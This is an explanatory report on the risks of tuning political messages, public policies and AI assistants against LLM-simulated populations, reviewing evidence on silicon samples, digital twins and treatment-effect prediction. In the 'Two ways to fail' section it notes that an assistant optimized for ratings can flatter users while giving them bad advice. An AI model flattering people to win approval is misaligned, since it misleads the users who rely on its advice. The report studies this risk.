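# Risks of optimizing policies, messages and AI systems against simulated populations

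## Simulated publics and what is tuned against them

A simulated population is a set of language-model agents, each instructed to answer or act as a particular kind of person or a specific individual. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of a person and a question, it will usually produce an answer that such a person could plausibly give. Campaigns, companies and researchers now ask simulated populations questions that they would once have asked voters, customers or residents. Some also produce many versions of a slogan, a public policy or an AI assistant and keep the version that the simulated people rate highest. This selection adds its own risks because it favors whatever gets high ratings from simulated people, some of which may not appeal to real people or may harm them.

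### From a persona to a small town

The simplest way to simulate a person is to give a language model a one-paragraph description, or persona, with an age, a job, a party and perhaps a line of biography. An invented persona might read, "You are 61, drive a bus in Leeds, rent your home and usually vote Labour." Asked whether the city should charge cars £5 to enter the centre and spend the money on buses, the model might answer, "I'd back it, so long as the buses actually turn up. My sister would be livid, she drives in every day." The persona doesn't mention a sister; the model generated her, along with the opinion, from patterns in its training text. Researchers can put the same question to a few thousand personas whose ages, incomes and parties match the census, then count the answers. The result is called a silicon sample, a set of survey answers from a language model in place of people.

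Personas made only of demographic facts are popular because anyone can draw them from public data. To see how additional data would help, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, created two simulated versions of each person in a sample of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One version had only the person's country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. The other also had about 175 of the person's own answers to a long European survey on health, work, money and family. The researchers then prompted the model to "try to predict how this same person would answer" a question that was not in the record. The fuller version's predictions were closer to the real answers but had some of the same faults.

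A digital twin is a simulated person built from detailed data about one real individual. The data can also come from interviews. For the twins in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the prompt includes the full transcript whenever someone asks a twin a question. All of these are role-playing simulators, meaning that their builders wrote instructions for a general model without changing the model itself. For a fine-tuned simulator, the builders also train the model on records of what real people said or did.

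Simulated survey respondents retain nothing after they answer, but *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave simulated people a memory and let them interact. Its 25 agents lived in Smallville, a video-game town, and each started with a one-paragraph biography. The software kept a diary, in plain English, of everything an agent saw or did. When the agent next had to act, the software scored each diary entry on three things: how recently the agent had drawn on it, how important it was (a language model had rated each event from 1 to 10), and how relevant it was to the current situation. The software put the three scores on a common scale, added them, and pasted the top entries into the prompt. Two or three times a game day, the model also drew broader conclusions from recent entries, such as that a student was devoted to his research, and the software added these to the diary.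 The model used the same material to write daily plans, which it revised as things happened.

The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days the invitation reached twelve others, and five turned up. Of the seven absentees, three pleaded other commitments when the researchers interviewed them, and four professed interest but had never put the party into their plans. (Park and colleagues point out that such verbs are shorthand, and imply no human-like agency.)

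A hundred people then ranked the agents' interview answers for believability, and placed them above answers that crowdworkers had written in character. This is a modest standard, because nobody compared Smallville with a real town, and a believable answer can still be one that no actual resident would give. The agents were also too agreeable to be a good test of proposals. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspected that this came from the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative. They advised that such agents "should never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design, though designers might use them for early prototypes or for tests too risky to run on people.

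### The optimization loop

A candidate, c, is the message, public policy or AI system that somebody is tuning. The procedure is much the same for all three.

1. Someone, often another language model, proposes a batch of candidates.
2. Each simulated person receives a candidate and responds, with a rating, a vote, a purchase or a conversation.
3. A scoring rule turns the responses into a number for each candidate, usually an average.
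4. The organisation keeps the candidates with the highest numbers. If the candidate is an AI system, its developers may instead adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.
5. New candidates, similar to the winners, go back to step 2.

The number in step 3 is the simulated value, S(c). If 620 of 1,000 simulated voters say they would support a measure after reading message c, S(c) is 0.62. The true value, H(c), is the score the same message would get from the real population that the simulated voters represent. H(c) has a definite value whether or not anyone measures it, and often nobody does until after the launch.

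So the loop raises S. What happens to H?

Real support may rise as much as S, rise less, stay the same or fall. Suppose that tuning lifts S from 0.50 to 0.62 and that real support moves from 0.50 to 0.53. The *transfer* is how much of the gain carries over, in this case a quarter. If the rest of the gain came from features of the simulator that real people do not share, such as a bias toward polite phrasing, the candidate has *overfitted to the simulator*. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the search selects for a higher S. Picking the best of five slogans applies little pressure, while a million rounds of training apply a great deal. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it the target.

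### Forecasting, exploring, optimizing

Some people use a simulated population only to make a forecast and don't run this loop. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with real ones in 14 races and found that the synthetic polls did worse: they missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has an interest in that result. Whatever caused the synthetic polls' errors, nobody had searched for the races where those errors were largest.

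Others use simulations to explore. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team on a simulation of a graduation ceremony, which grew to 13,000 agents who moved, talked and passed on news under various emergencies. The team used it to expose their own assumptions, not to find the highest-scoring plan, and it shaped volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning. A false picture of a crowd could still mislead such a team, but people who know the building and the event debate the ideas they get from the simulation before making a decision.

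Optimizing differs from both because the search itself adds error by favoring options that the simulator overrates. Suppose a simulator overrates by ten points any slogan with the phrase "hard-working families". Someone forecasting the response to a single slogan, chosen without the simulator, is misled by this flaw only if the slogan happens to contain the phrase. Someone who uses the same simulator to compare a thousand slogans and keeps the top ten will probably find the phrase in most of them.

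A team can cross the boundary between brainstorming and optimization without noticing, because even keeping whichever idea scored highest is a small optimization. Published guidance does not always mark this boundary. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab whose team has drawn up rules for political parties. The rules advise against using simulated focus groups to learn how voters make sense of politics. They allow parties to rely on the groups to decide what to do, such as which message to send, if the stakes are low enough and the simulated voters are close enough to real ones. A party could use them for internal brainstorming, for example, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. These conditions are sensible, but in Karpas's account none of them concerns how many options the party compares. A party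 could meet them while testing ten thousand slogans for a leaflet, and the winning slogan's score could still greatly overstate how well it would work on real voters.

### Who does this, and to what

Messages are the most visible case. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists in the United States used simulated voters during the 2026 midterm campaign. One of their tools, from the company Aaru, creates agents that resemble an area's voters and polls them on a politician or an issue. It can also test advertisements by predicting how voters may respond. The article documents polling and a tool that could be used to optimize advertisements, but it does not report that any particular campaign chose an advertisement this way.

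The evidence is much thinner for public policy. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) says governments are "increasingly turning to AI" to anticipate public reactions, but names none. Li and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, policymakers had not adopted simulations of this kind. That makes their own university team the best-documented user, and its work was exploratory. Vendors are trying to sell simulations to governments. Ben Warner, a former Downing Street adviser, co-founded Electric Twin, which sells "synthetic audiences", and wants ministries to test policies on them. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, he complains that procurement rules make it very hard to sell to the British government. The article says the product is 96% accurate but does not explain how this was measured.

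Researchers have built parts of a loop that generates policies, simulates their effects and selects among them. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) had language-model residents from different communities in a city vote in a referendum on transit proposals, by ranking them or by approving as many as they liked. Fujitsu's *Policy Twin* covers the whole loop. It turns the policies of several local governments into flowcharts, generates new candidates from the successful ones, compares their simulated effects and lets an official pick the policy with the largest effect. However, Fujitsu's description does not establish that the simulated effects come from language-model people. Two research systems, the LLM Economist and PolicySim, do use simulated people to search for tax rules and platform rules, respectively.

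AI systems are the third kind of candidate and the easiest to tune heavily, because software can be revised repeatedly without anyone rewriting it by hand. The simulated person is a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation. Research teams have trained assistants against such simulators and then tested some of those assistants on real people, so much of the direct evidence about transfer from simulated to real people concerns assistants.

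### Why people do it

The plainest reason to simulate a public is to save money. Qu's *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, an MIT prize essay in favour of simulation, cites a 2023 experiment that produced the equivalent of a survey of more than 2,000 people for $29. In politics, speed matters as much. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), Allen Porter describes a campaign manager tempted to ask a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think, and to get within minutes a persuasive answer that "no voter actually gave". Warner recalls working on a prime minister's green industrial plan when many questions had no survey data and there was no time to collect any. Pollsters also struggle to get younger people and people without degrees on the phone, and strategists quoted in Pazzanese's *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure* (2026)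 expect synthetic cohorts to stand in for them.

The low cost of simulated respondents also increases optimization pressure. A campaign that might test five slogans on paid human respondents can test five thousand on simulated ones, which cost about a cent each.

The most serious argument for simulation is that some experiments would hurt people. Qu gives the examples of removing affirmative action from college admissions to see what happens, which could set some applicants back for life, and halving the number of skilled-worker visas. Researchers also can't start a real panic at a graduation ceremony. These are good reasons to simulate, but they are awkward reasons to optimize. The case for relying on S is strongest where a trial on real people would be wrong, but its errors are also hardest to catch there, because nobody can check H(c) before the policy takes effect.

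### Two ways to fail

In the first kind of failure, simulated approval S(c) is high but real approval H(c) is not. For example, a slogan that scores well in the simulation bores real voters, or residents who were predicted to welcome a congestion charge hate it. A test on enough real people will reveal this prediction error.

The second kind can happen even with a perfect simulator, because people may approve of things that are against their interests. A misleading advertisement can persuade people to vote for a policy that will make them poorer, and an assistant that flatters its users can earn high ratings while giving them bad advice. In such cases S(c) and H(c) are both high and agree, so only asking real people whether they approve will not reveal the mistake. Detecting it requires checking something other than approval, such as whether the claims were true or how people fared afterwards.

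The remedies can conflict. More accurate simulated people shrink the gap between S and H, but they also make it easier to find the message that moves a real person against that person's own interests. Sara Fagen, a Republican data consultant whom Pazzanese quotes, expects that campaigns will eventually be able to send 20 million voters "20 million different campaigns" at the press of a button. If that happens, more accurate simulation cannot protect voters, because that accuracy would make the messages work.

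## How closely simulated answers match real ones

Simulated people answer ordinary questions differently from real people, so simulated value differs from true value even before anyone optimizes against the simulation. The apparent size of the difference depends on whether one compares whole populations, groups within them or individuals.

### Right totals, wrong people

A simulation is accurate at the population level if the share of simulated people who give an answer is close to the share of real people who give it. It is accurate at the subgroup level if the same holds within each group, such as renters or Republicans. It is accurate at the individual level if each digital twin gives the same answer as the person it simulates.

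A simulation can estimate a population's overall support accurately and still be wrong about subgroups, because their errors can cancel. If a group makes up a fraction w of the population and the simulation overstates its support by e points, the error in the total is the sum of w × e over all the groups. Where the simulation understates support, e is negative and offsets overstatements elsewhere. The table shows this for an invented town of 1,000 people, half of them under 40, who answer a question about a congestion charge.

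| | Real residents | Compressed simulation | Exaggerated simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the whole town | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Support among under-40s | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| Support among the over-40s | 30% | 45% | 5% |
| Residents whose own answer it matches | | 52% | 68% |

Both simulations match the town as a whole exactly but get the age groups badly wrong. The last row assumes that age is the only information the simulation has about each resident. Under that assumption, the compressed simulation matches barely more residents than a coin flip would. The exaggerated one does much better because it gives nearly all young people the same answer, and when only age is known, giving every young person the young majority's answer matches the most individuals. Tuning a simulator for individual accuracy can therefore make its subgroups less accurate.

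Whether simulated answers need to match real ones for the whole population, for a group or for each individual depends on what is being optimized. A national slogan needs accurate totals for the whole population, a leaflet for pensioners needs accurate answers for pensioners as a group, and an assistant that adapts to each user needs accurate answers for each individual.

### What a two-hour interview adds

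The best-known evidence for digital twins comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), for which a Stanford team interviewed 1,052 Americans. Its well-known 85% figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, as Peng, Gui and colleagues explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Many people's answers changed in those two weeks, so the twins gave their humans' real answers less than 85% of the time.

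The Stanford team has since rerun the twins on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and rewritten the paper as Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Its main test uses 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The right-hand column below divides each result by 79.5%, the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again.

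| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

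Someone who knows nothing about any individual can reach a relative accuracy of 75% by always picking the most popular answer. The demographic twins hardly improved on that. Using the interview recovered half of the remaining 20 points, and using the interview and survey answers together recovered two thirds. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than "85%" suggests.

Most of the benefit came from the facts in the interviews rather than from the way people talked. Accuracy fell only to 68.7% when the researchers cut the transcripts to bullet points, and to 67.1% when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The interview directly answered about one question in ten. For about four in ten, it gave the model information from which to infer an answer. For example, a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor.

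Interviews did not improve the twins' predictions of choices with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 when based on demographic facts and by 0.29 when based on all the data about each participant. Predicting the average choice for every player would have been off by 0.28. The twins tended to choose whatever earned the most, even when given people's accounts of their own lives. This is a reason for caution in simulating a tax or a subsidy, where what people do matters more than the attitudes they report.

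Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test, using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Earlier twins built from this dataset had matched 72% of held-back answers, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. The team preregistered the outcomes and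 the basic analysis, fixing them in advance.

The accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the answer of the person it simulates. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Simulated people based on only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the model averaged 0.734 with no information about anyone. Even random answers scored 0.629.

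The extra data did help to tell people apart. For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which is 1 if the twins' answers put everyone in the right order with the right relative spacing, and 0 if a twin's answer is no guide to the person's. The average was 0.20, against 0.15 with demographic facts only. A correlation of 0.20 is weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Correlation can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the extra data might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the twins with more data put the two people in the right order.

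Two other errors matter more for anyone who uses twins as a poll. The twins varied too little, with a smaller spread of answers than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were off as well, by 0.35 standard deviations in a typical case. More twins will not fix this. If b is the model's bias, s the spread of simulated answers and n the number of simulated people, the expected squared error of a simulated average is

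b² + s²/n,

and a larger n shrinks only the second term. With b at 0.35 standard deviations of the human answers, b² alone is about 0.12. A random sample of only ten real people has an expected squared error of 0.10, so by this measure an unlimited supply of twins was worth roughly ten respondents.

Some biases consistently shifted the twins' answers in one direction. Compared with the people they simulated, the twins were more inclined to think that people are fair, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, more supportive of regulating fees and surcharges, and more comfortable with hiring by algorithm. A government that tested a health tax on such twins would overestimate public support for it, and would do so with every batch of twins it created with that model.

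The Stanford twins looked much better partly because the two studies measured accuracy differently. The original Stanford paper calculated correlations across questions for one person at a time. A twin can score well on that measure without reflecting anything particular to that person, because some answers are popular with nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for one question at a time, which is closer to what a campaign needs to predict who will respond to a message.

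The choice of model probably explains less. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1 but also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the best correlation they got from any setup was 0.23. The questions probably matter a good deal. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes close to ones people had already described in their interviews and other answers, whereas many of the 19 new studies put people in situations unlike anything in their records.

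The newer Stanford results support part of Peng and colleagues' criticism and counter another part. Demographic twins agreed with an anonymous, generic simulation 75% of the time and with their own human only 61% of the time. Twins with the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with their own human 73% of the time, so a well-informed twin can be more than a stereotype on familiar subjects. Both teams also found twins too rational, Park and colleagues in the economic games and Peng and colleagues on questions with objectively correct answers, which the twins got right more often than their humans did.

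### Tests against real polls

Most users of silicon samples want totals rather than individual answers, and the method matches totals best on questions that pollsters have asked many times before. Verasight, the survey company whose Senate test appeared above, has published a series of comparisons between simulated and real answers. In the first, which Morris described in *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (2025), silicon samples came within four points of human totals on familiar political questions. Errors within subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest groups, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

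The company later tested THESEUS, a system of digital twins described in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. The average error was 6.6 points on totals, but 13.8 among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans. As in the invented town, errors within the parties partly cancel in the total. Raising the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7, about as the formula above predicts.

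The Senate test of November 2026 is more informative because the model answered before the elections. For each of 14 states, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million population cells, which they had adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and current party loyalties. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol how likely each persona was to vote for each side and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election. Verasight counted 9 correct winners for the simulation and 10 for polling averages from the day of the freeze. A difference of one race is too small to favor either method. The difference in error, 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polling averages, is better evidence, though 14 races are still few.

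Much of that difference came from a lean that both methods shared. The simulation ran 5.7 points too Republican on average, and the polls ran 3.8 points too Republican. With each method's lean subtracted, the typical error is about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that real polls elsewhere also generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Adjusting the simulated voters to the 2024 result may have tied them to an electorate that had since changed. The simulation was least accurate for the groups that this adjustment helps least, which are young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024.

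Verasight has a commercial interest, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, published its own test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Peng and colleagues had also found that twins were less accurate for some groups, in their case people with lower incomes, less education or views far from the political centre. If the errors fall mostly on particular groups, those groups also face most of the risk from anything tuned on the simulation, and a good average score will not reveal this.

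### Exaggerated groups or flattened ones

Pew and Verasight found subgroup errors in opposite directions. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. Verasight's simulated Senate voters got the direction of most divides right but understated their size. In the company's THESEUS test, the simulated answers for every party group were also too close to an even split.

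A simulation could exaggerate a majority or understate it, depending on how it turns each persona into an answer. Suppose that 70% of young people favour a measure. If the model gives each young persona its single most likely answer, nearly all of them will be in favour. The exaggerated column in the table of the invented town shows this effect, which fits the near-universal answers in Pew's results. Verasight instead asked for a probability for each persona. Those probabilities might be too close to 50%, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error. If each young persona gets a 60% chance of being in favour, the average will also be 60% instead of 70%.

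Park and colleagues' data show that compression and exaggeration can also occur together. Across General Social Survey questions, the answers of their demographic twins had only 0.70 times the spread of the human answers. But the twins' answers were much more strongly correlated with ideology, at 0.57 on average compared with 0.26 for real people. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' answers is roughly proportional to the correlation times the spread, which gives 0.57 × 0.70 = 0.40 for the twins and 0.26 for people. The gap was therefore about one and a half times as large among the twins as among real people. With the interview and survey answers added, the same rough calculation gives 0.33, so the exaggeration shrinks by about half.

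The difference in method plausibly explains the disagreement, though perhaps not fully. Verasight looked at votes, while Pew looked at a wider range of opinions. The model matters too. When Park and colleagues ran their demographic twins on the older GPT-4o, they saw little compression of the overall spread. Putting the same questions to the same personas and scoring the answers both ways would test the explanation directly.

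A campaign would wrongly think one message suits everybody if its simulated voters were too alike. If the simulation instead exaggerated the differences between groups, the campaign would see whole groups as unwinnable when a third of their members might have listened.

### When the model has already read the answers

A model trained on the results of a survey can reproduce them without simulating anybody, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Leakage makes a simulator look better in tests than it will be in use, because it is easiest to test on old polls and published experiments. It may have affected one influential early result. According to Verasight, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a model descriptions of real Americans from election surveys between 2012 and 2020, and its predictions matched 90% of their actual votes. The model could have learned from news articles how each kind of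 voter had behaved in those elections.

Peng and colleagues found what looks like leakage in a test of the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment that textbooks and papers have described many times, but not at all in a newly designed one. If the twins had been simulating the human tendency behind the effect, the change of setting should not have mattered so much.

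Leakage is a weaker objection to the Stanford results. Nobody had published the 1,052 participants' answers, so the model could not have memorised them. It could have been trained on the published totals of earlier General Social Surveys, but always choosing the most common answer from the 2022 survey matched only 56.3% of the participants' answers on the questions the two surveys shared. The roughly ten points that an interview added to a demographic twin's accuracy must have come from what the participant said in it. The researchers also compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, and dropped 27 survey questions that largely repeated an interview question.

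Elections that have not yet taken place avoid this problem, which is one reason other researchers studied the 2026 midterms. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic human respondents in polls before those elections. But elections are a familiar subject, with decades of commentary about who votes for whom. A model has much less to draw on when judging a new slogan or an untried policy, and optimization is designed to produce new ones. A simulator's score on old questions is therefore likely to overstate how well it will judge them.

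### Models, prompts and invented people

Someone who builds a simulated population makes dozens of small choices that would not affect a real one. Changing the order of the facts in a persona can shift a total by ten points or more. Newer models and longer prompts do not reliably improve accuracy. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tested an upgrade to GPT-5, reasoning before answering, and added information about each person's turnout and attitudes. These changes sometimes reduced accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration missed by 11.3 points.

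Simulated answers can also change over time, since companies update the models behind their products. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups while playing the role of various Americans. The average ratings were close to those of a major human survey, but they varied far less than people's ratings, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

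Simulated answers can be consistent without being accurate. A marketing study by Jahn and colleagues, summarised by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026) in *Consistently Wrong*, repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples alongside 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. If a team reruns its simulation and gets the same winning slogan, that shows the simulator is consistent, but not that real voters would prefer the slogan.

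Personas can be wrong before they answer any questions. Census tables supply age, sex and income, but not hobbies, worries or a life story, so builders often ask a language model to write those. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University simulated the 2024 American presidential election using personas that a model had written to varying degrees. The more of each persona the model wrote, the further the result moved toward the Democrats. With the most freely written personas, the Democrats won every state, whereas Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 in the real election.

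This error is separate from errors in individual answers, because a simulator that predicted every person's answers perfectly could still get an election wrong if its simulated electorate didn't match the real one. One invented detail, like the sister in the congestion-charge example, does no harm on its own, but a million invented biographies that lean the same way misrepresent the population. Verasight draws personas from a population table adjusted to real election results, which prevents the worst of this, but its Senate forecasts still leaned too Republican. Li and colleagues' simulation leaned far too Democratic, while Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in theirs.

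### The case for optimism

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues made the fullest case for the method in a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They accept most of the criticisms, including that simulated people are too uniform, carry systematic biases, and tend to give answers that seem likely to please the person asking. They also accept that simulations can reach humanlike answers through processes unlike human ones, and that success in one setting may not carry over to another. They argue that these are tractable engineering problems, which richer descriptions of people and training on social-science data should reduce. They recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and exploration, and expect wider uses as models improve.

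The newest Stanford results are the best evidence that detailed data about real people can reduce distortions in simulated answers. Park and colleagues measured eight known distortions, including too little variation between answers and exaggerated ideology, as well as errors in treatment effects. Adding people's interviews and survey answers removed about half of the typical distortion. Fine-tuning a smaller, openly available model on the same material removed 69% and raised the share of matching answers to 75.2%, close to people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Fine-tuning on demographic facts alone removed only 28%, so the gains seem to come more from the detailed data than from training as such.

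The fine-tuned model and a conventional statistical model that used no language model had both learned from other participants' answers to the same questions they were predicting. The statistical model matched 72.6% of answers, about as many as the best-informed twins on Claude Opus 5.5. Someone testing a new slogan has no such answers to train on. The prompted twins don't need them, but each required a person to complete a long interview and surveys, for which Stanford paid $60. Neither richer data nor fine-tuning reduced the distortion in the economic games; fine-tuning made the answers too generous instead of too self-interested.

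Anthis and colleagues' advice about pilot studies is still reasonable given this evidence. A simulator that is right about familiar attitudes but unreliable on new ones can be good enough for a pilot, provided that real people take part in the next stage.

### Measurement or prediction?

Some pollsters object to simulated respondents for reasons that better accuracy would not resolve. 50+1 (2026), a website that collects and averages polls, refuses to include synthetic ones. It describes a "poll" release whose closing note revealed that the respondents were artificial agents from the company Aaru. Pew has a similar rule for its own work. "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," writes Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, gave the reason in an interview, saying that "polling is fundamentally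 about humans" (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

On this view, a poll measures opinion and a silicon sample predicts what the poll would find. The two may give the same result, but only the poll responds directly to current opinion. If a town turns against its new bus lanes over a week and nobody writes about it, a poll of residents can pick up the change, but a model can't unless someone gives it new information.

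Ordinary polls also involve a good deal of prediction, as defenders of synthetic polls can point out, but they start from real people's answers to the question at hand, which a silicon sample doesn't have. Pollsters weight their respondents to make up for the people who don't answer, and before an election they guess who will vote. Their polls also miss, as they did in 2026, so a silicon sample could in principle be more accurate on some question.

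By the usual formula, a random sample of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. A vendor could report the same margin for a poll of 5,000 agents, but it would describe only how much the result might change if the same model answered for another 5,000 personas. When Verasight ran THESEUS with 5,000 agents, its results differed from real answers by an average of 6.7 points.

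## Whether simulations predict how people respond to a change

Optimization depends on *treatment effects*, the changes in people's answers or behaviour that a message or policy causes. Current opinion matters much less. Suppose that B per cent of a town supports a measure before anyone sends out a leaflet, and that leaflet c adds τ(c) points. Support afterwards is B + τ(c), so the difference between leaflets a and b is

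τ(a) − τ(b),

and B has dropped out. A simulator can be badly wrong about B and still pick the better leaflet, or exactly right about B and pick the worse one.

For example, a council might be able to afford only one leaflet about its congestion charge. It could use the leaflet to list the bus routes the charge would pay for (leaflet A) or to ask residents to picture their street in 2050 (leaflet B). The figures below are invented.

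| Support for the charge | Real residents | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Leaflet A (bus routes) | 54% | 53% | 65% |
| Leaflet B (the street in 2050) | 51% | 58% | 61% |

The first simulator estimates current opinion exactly, but a council that relies on it sends leaflet B and gains one point instead of the four it would have gained with leaflet A. The second simulator's estimate of current opinion is off by ten points, yet a council that relies on it sends leaflet A. The first simulator would still score much better in a test against current opinion.

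### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that language models can predict treatment effects comes from Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer, who gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group something different, such as one of two arguments, and compare the groups' answers. The team gave GPT-4 the same material along with descriptions of varied Americans, and used the difference between two groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect.

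*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for studies unpublished when the model was trained, so leaked results can't explain the success. The latest version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Nature*), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and the main findings hold up. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, and prominent open-weight models also did well.

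However, the predicted effects were about twice the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study for The Conversation. Correlation can't reveal this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. A campaign that relied on such a simulator would expect four extra points of support and get two, which is a transfer of one half. The error wouldn't change which leaflet the campaign chose, but it could lead the campaign to print one that wasn't worth printing.

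Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the simulations on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments against the same outcome, which is closer to a campaign's problem than a pool of unrelated experiments is. The correlations were lower for the megastudies but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

Other tests give similar results. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who reran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as when a leaflet persuades renters but annoys homeowners. Anyone who wants to send different messages to different voters needs to predict these interactions. Fine-tuning may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models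 on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 past experiments, which improved predictions even for studies outside the training set.

### Good baselines, wrong effects

The invented council's problem also occurs in real data. In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) scored the same simulations on both kinds of accuracy. Their main dataset came from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 short interventions about climate change, or none. Three models received each person's demographic details and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and pro-environmental action.

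The models estimated current belief well, with errors of less than one point on a 100-point scale when averaged over countries. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about nine points on average across the three outcomes. Ordinary linear regression was off by 4.3 points, though it had the advantage of being fitted to participants' answers.

Better prompts did not reliably fix this. When Li and Ji added example answers from similar respondents, the rank correlation between the simulated countries and the real ones rose from about 0.39 to 0.65. But for one model, Claude 3 Haiku, the same change raised the error in the effects on action from 8.4 points to 44.2. A team that chose its prompt by checking it against a survey would have adopted this one. That check would also not have shown the team where the simulation was safe to use. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini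 was most accurate about individual answers, only two were among its ten best for treatment effects.

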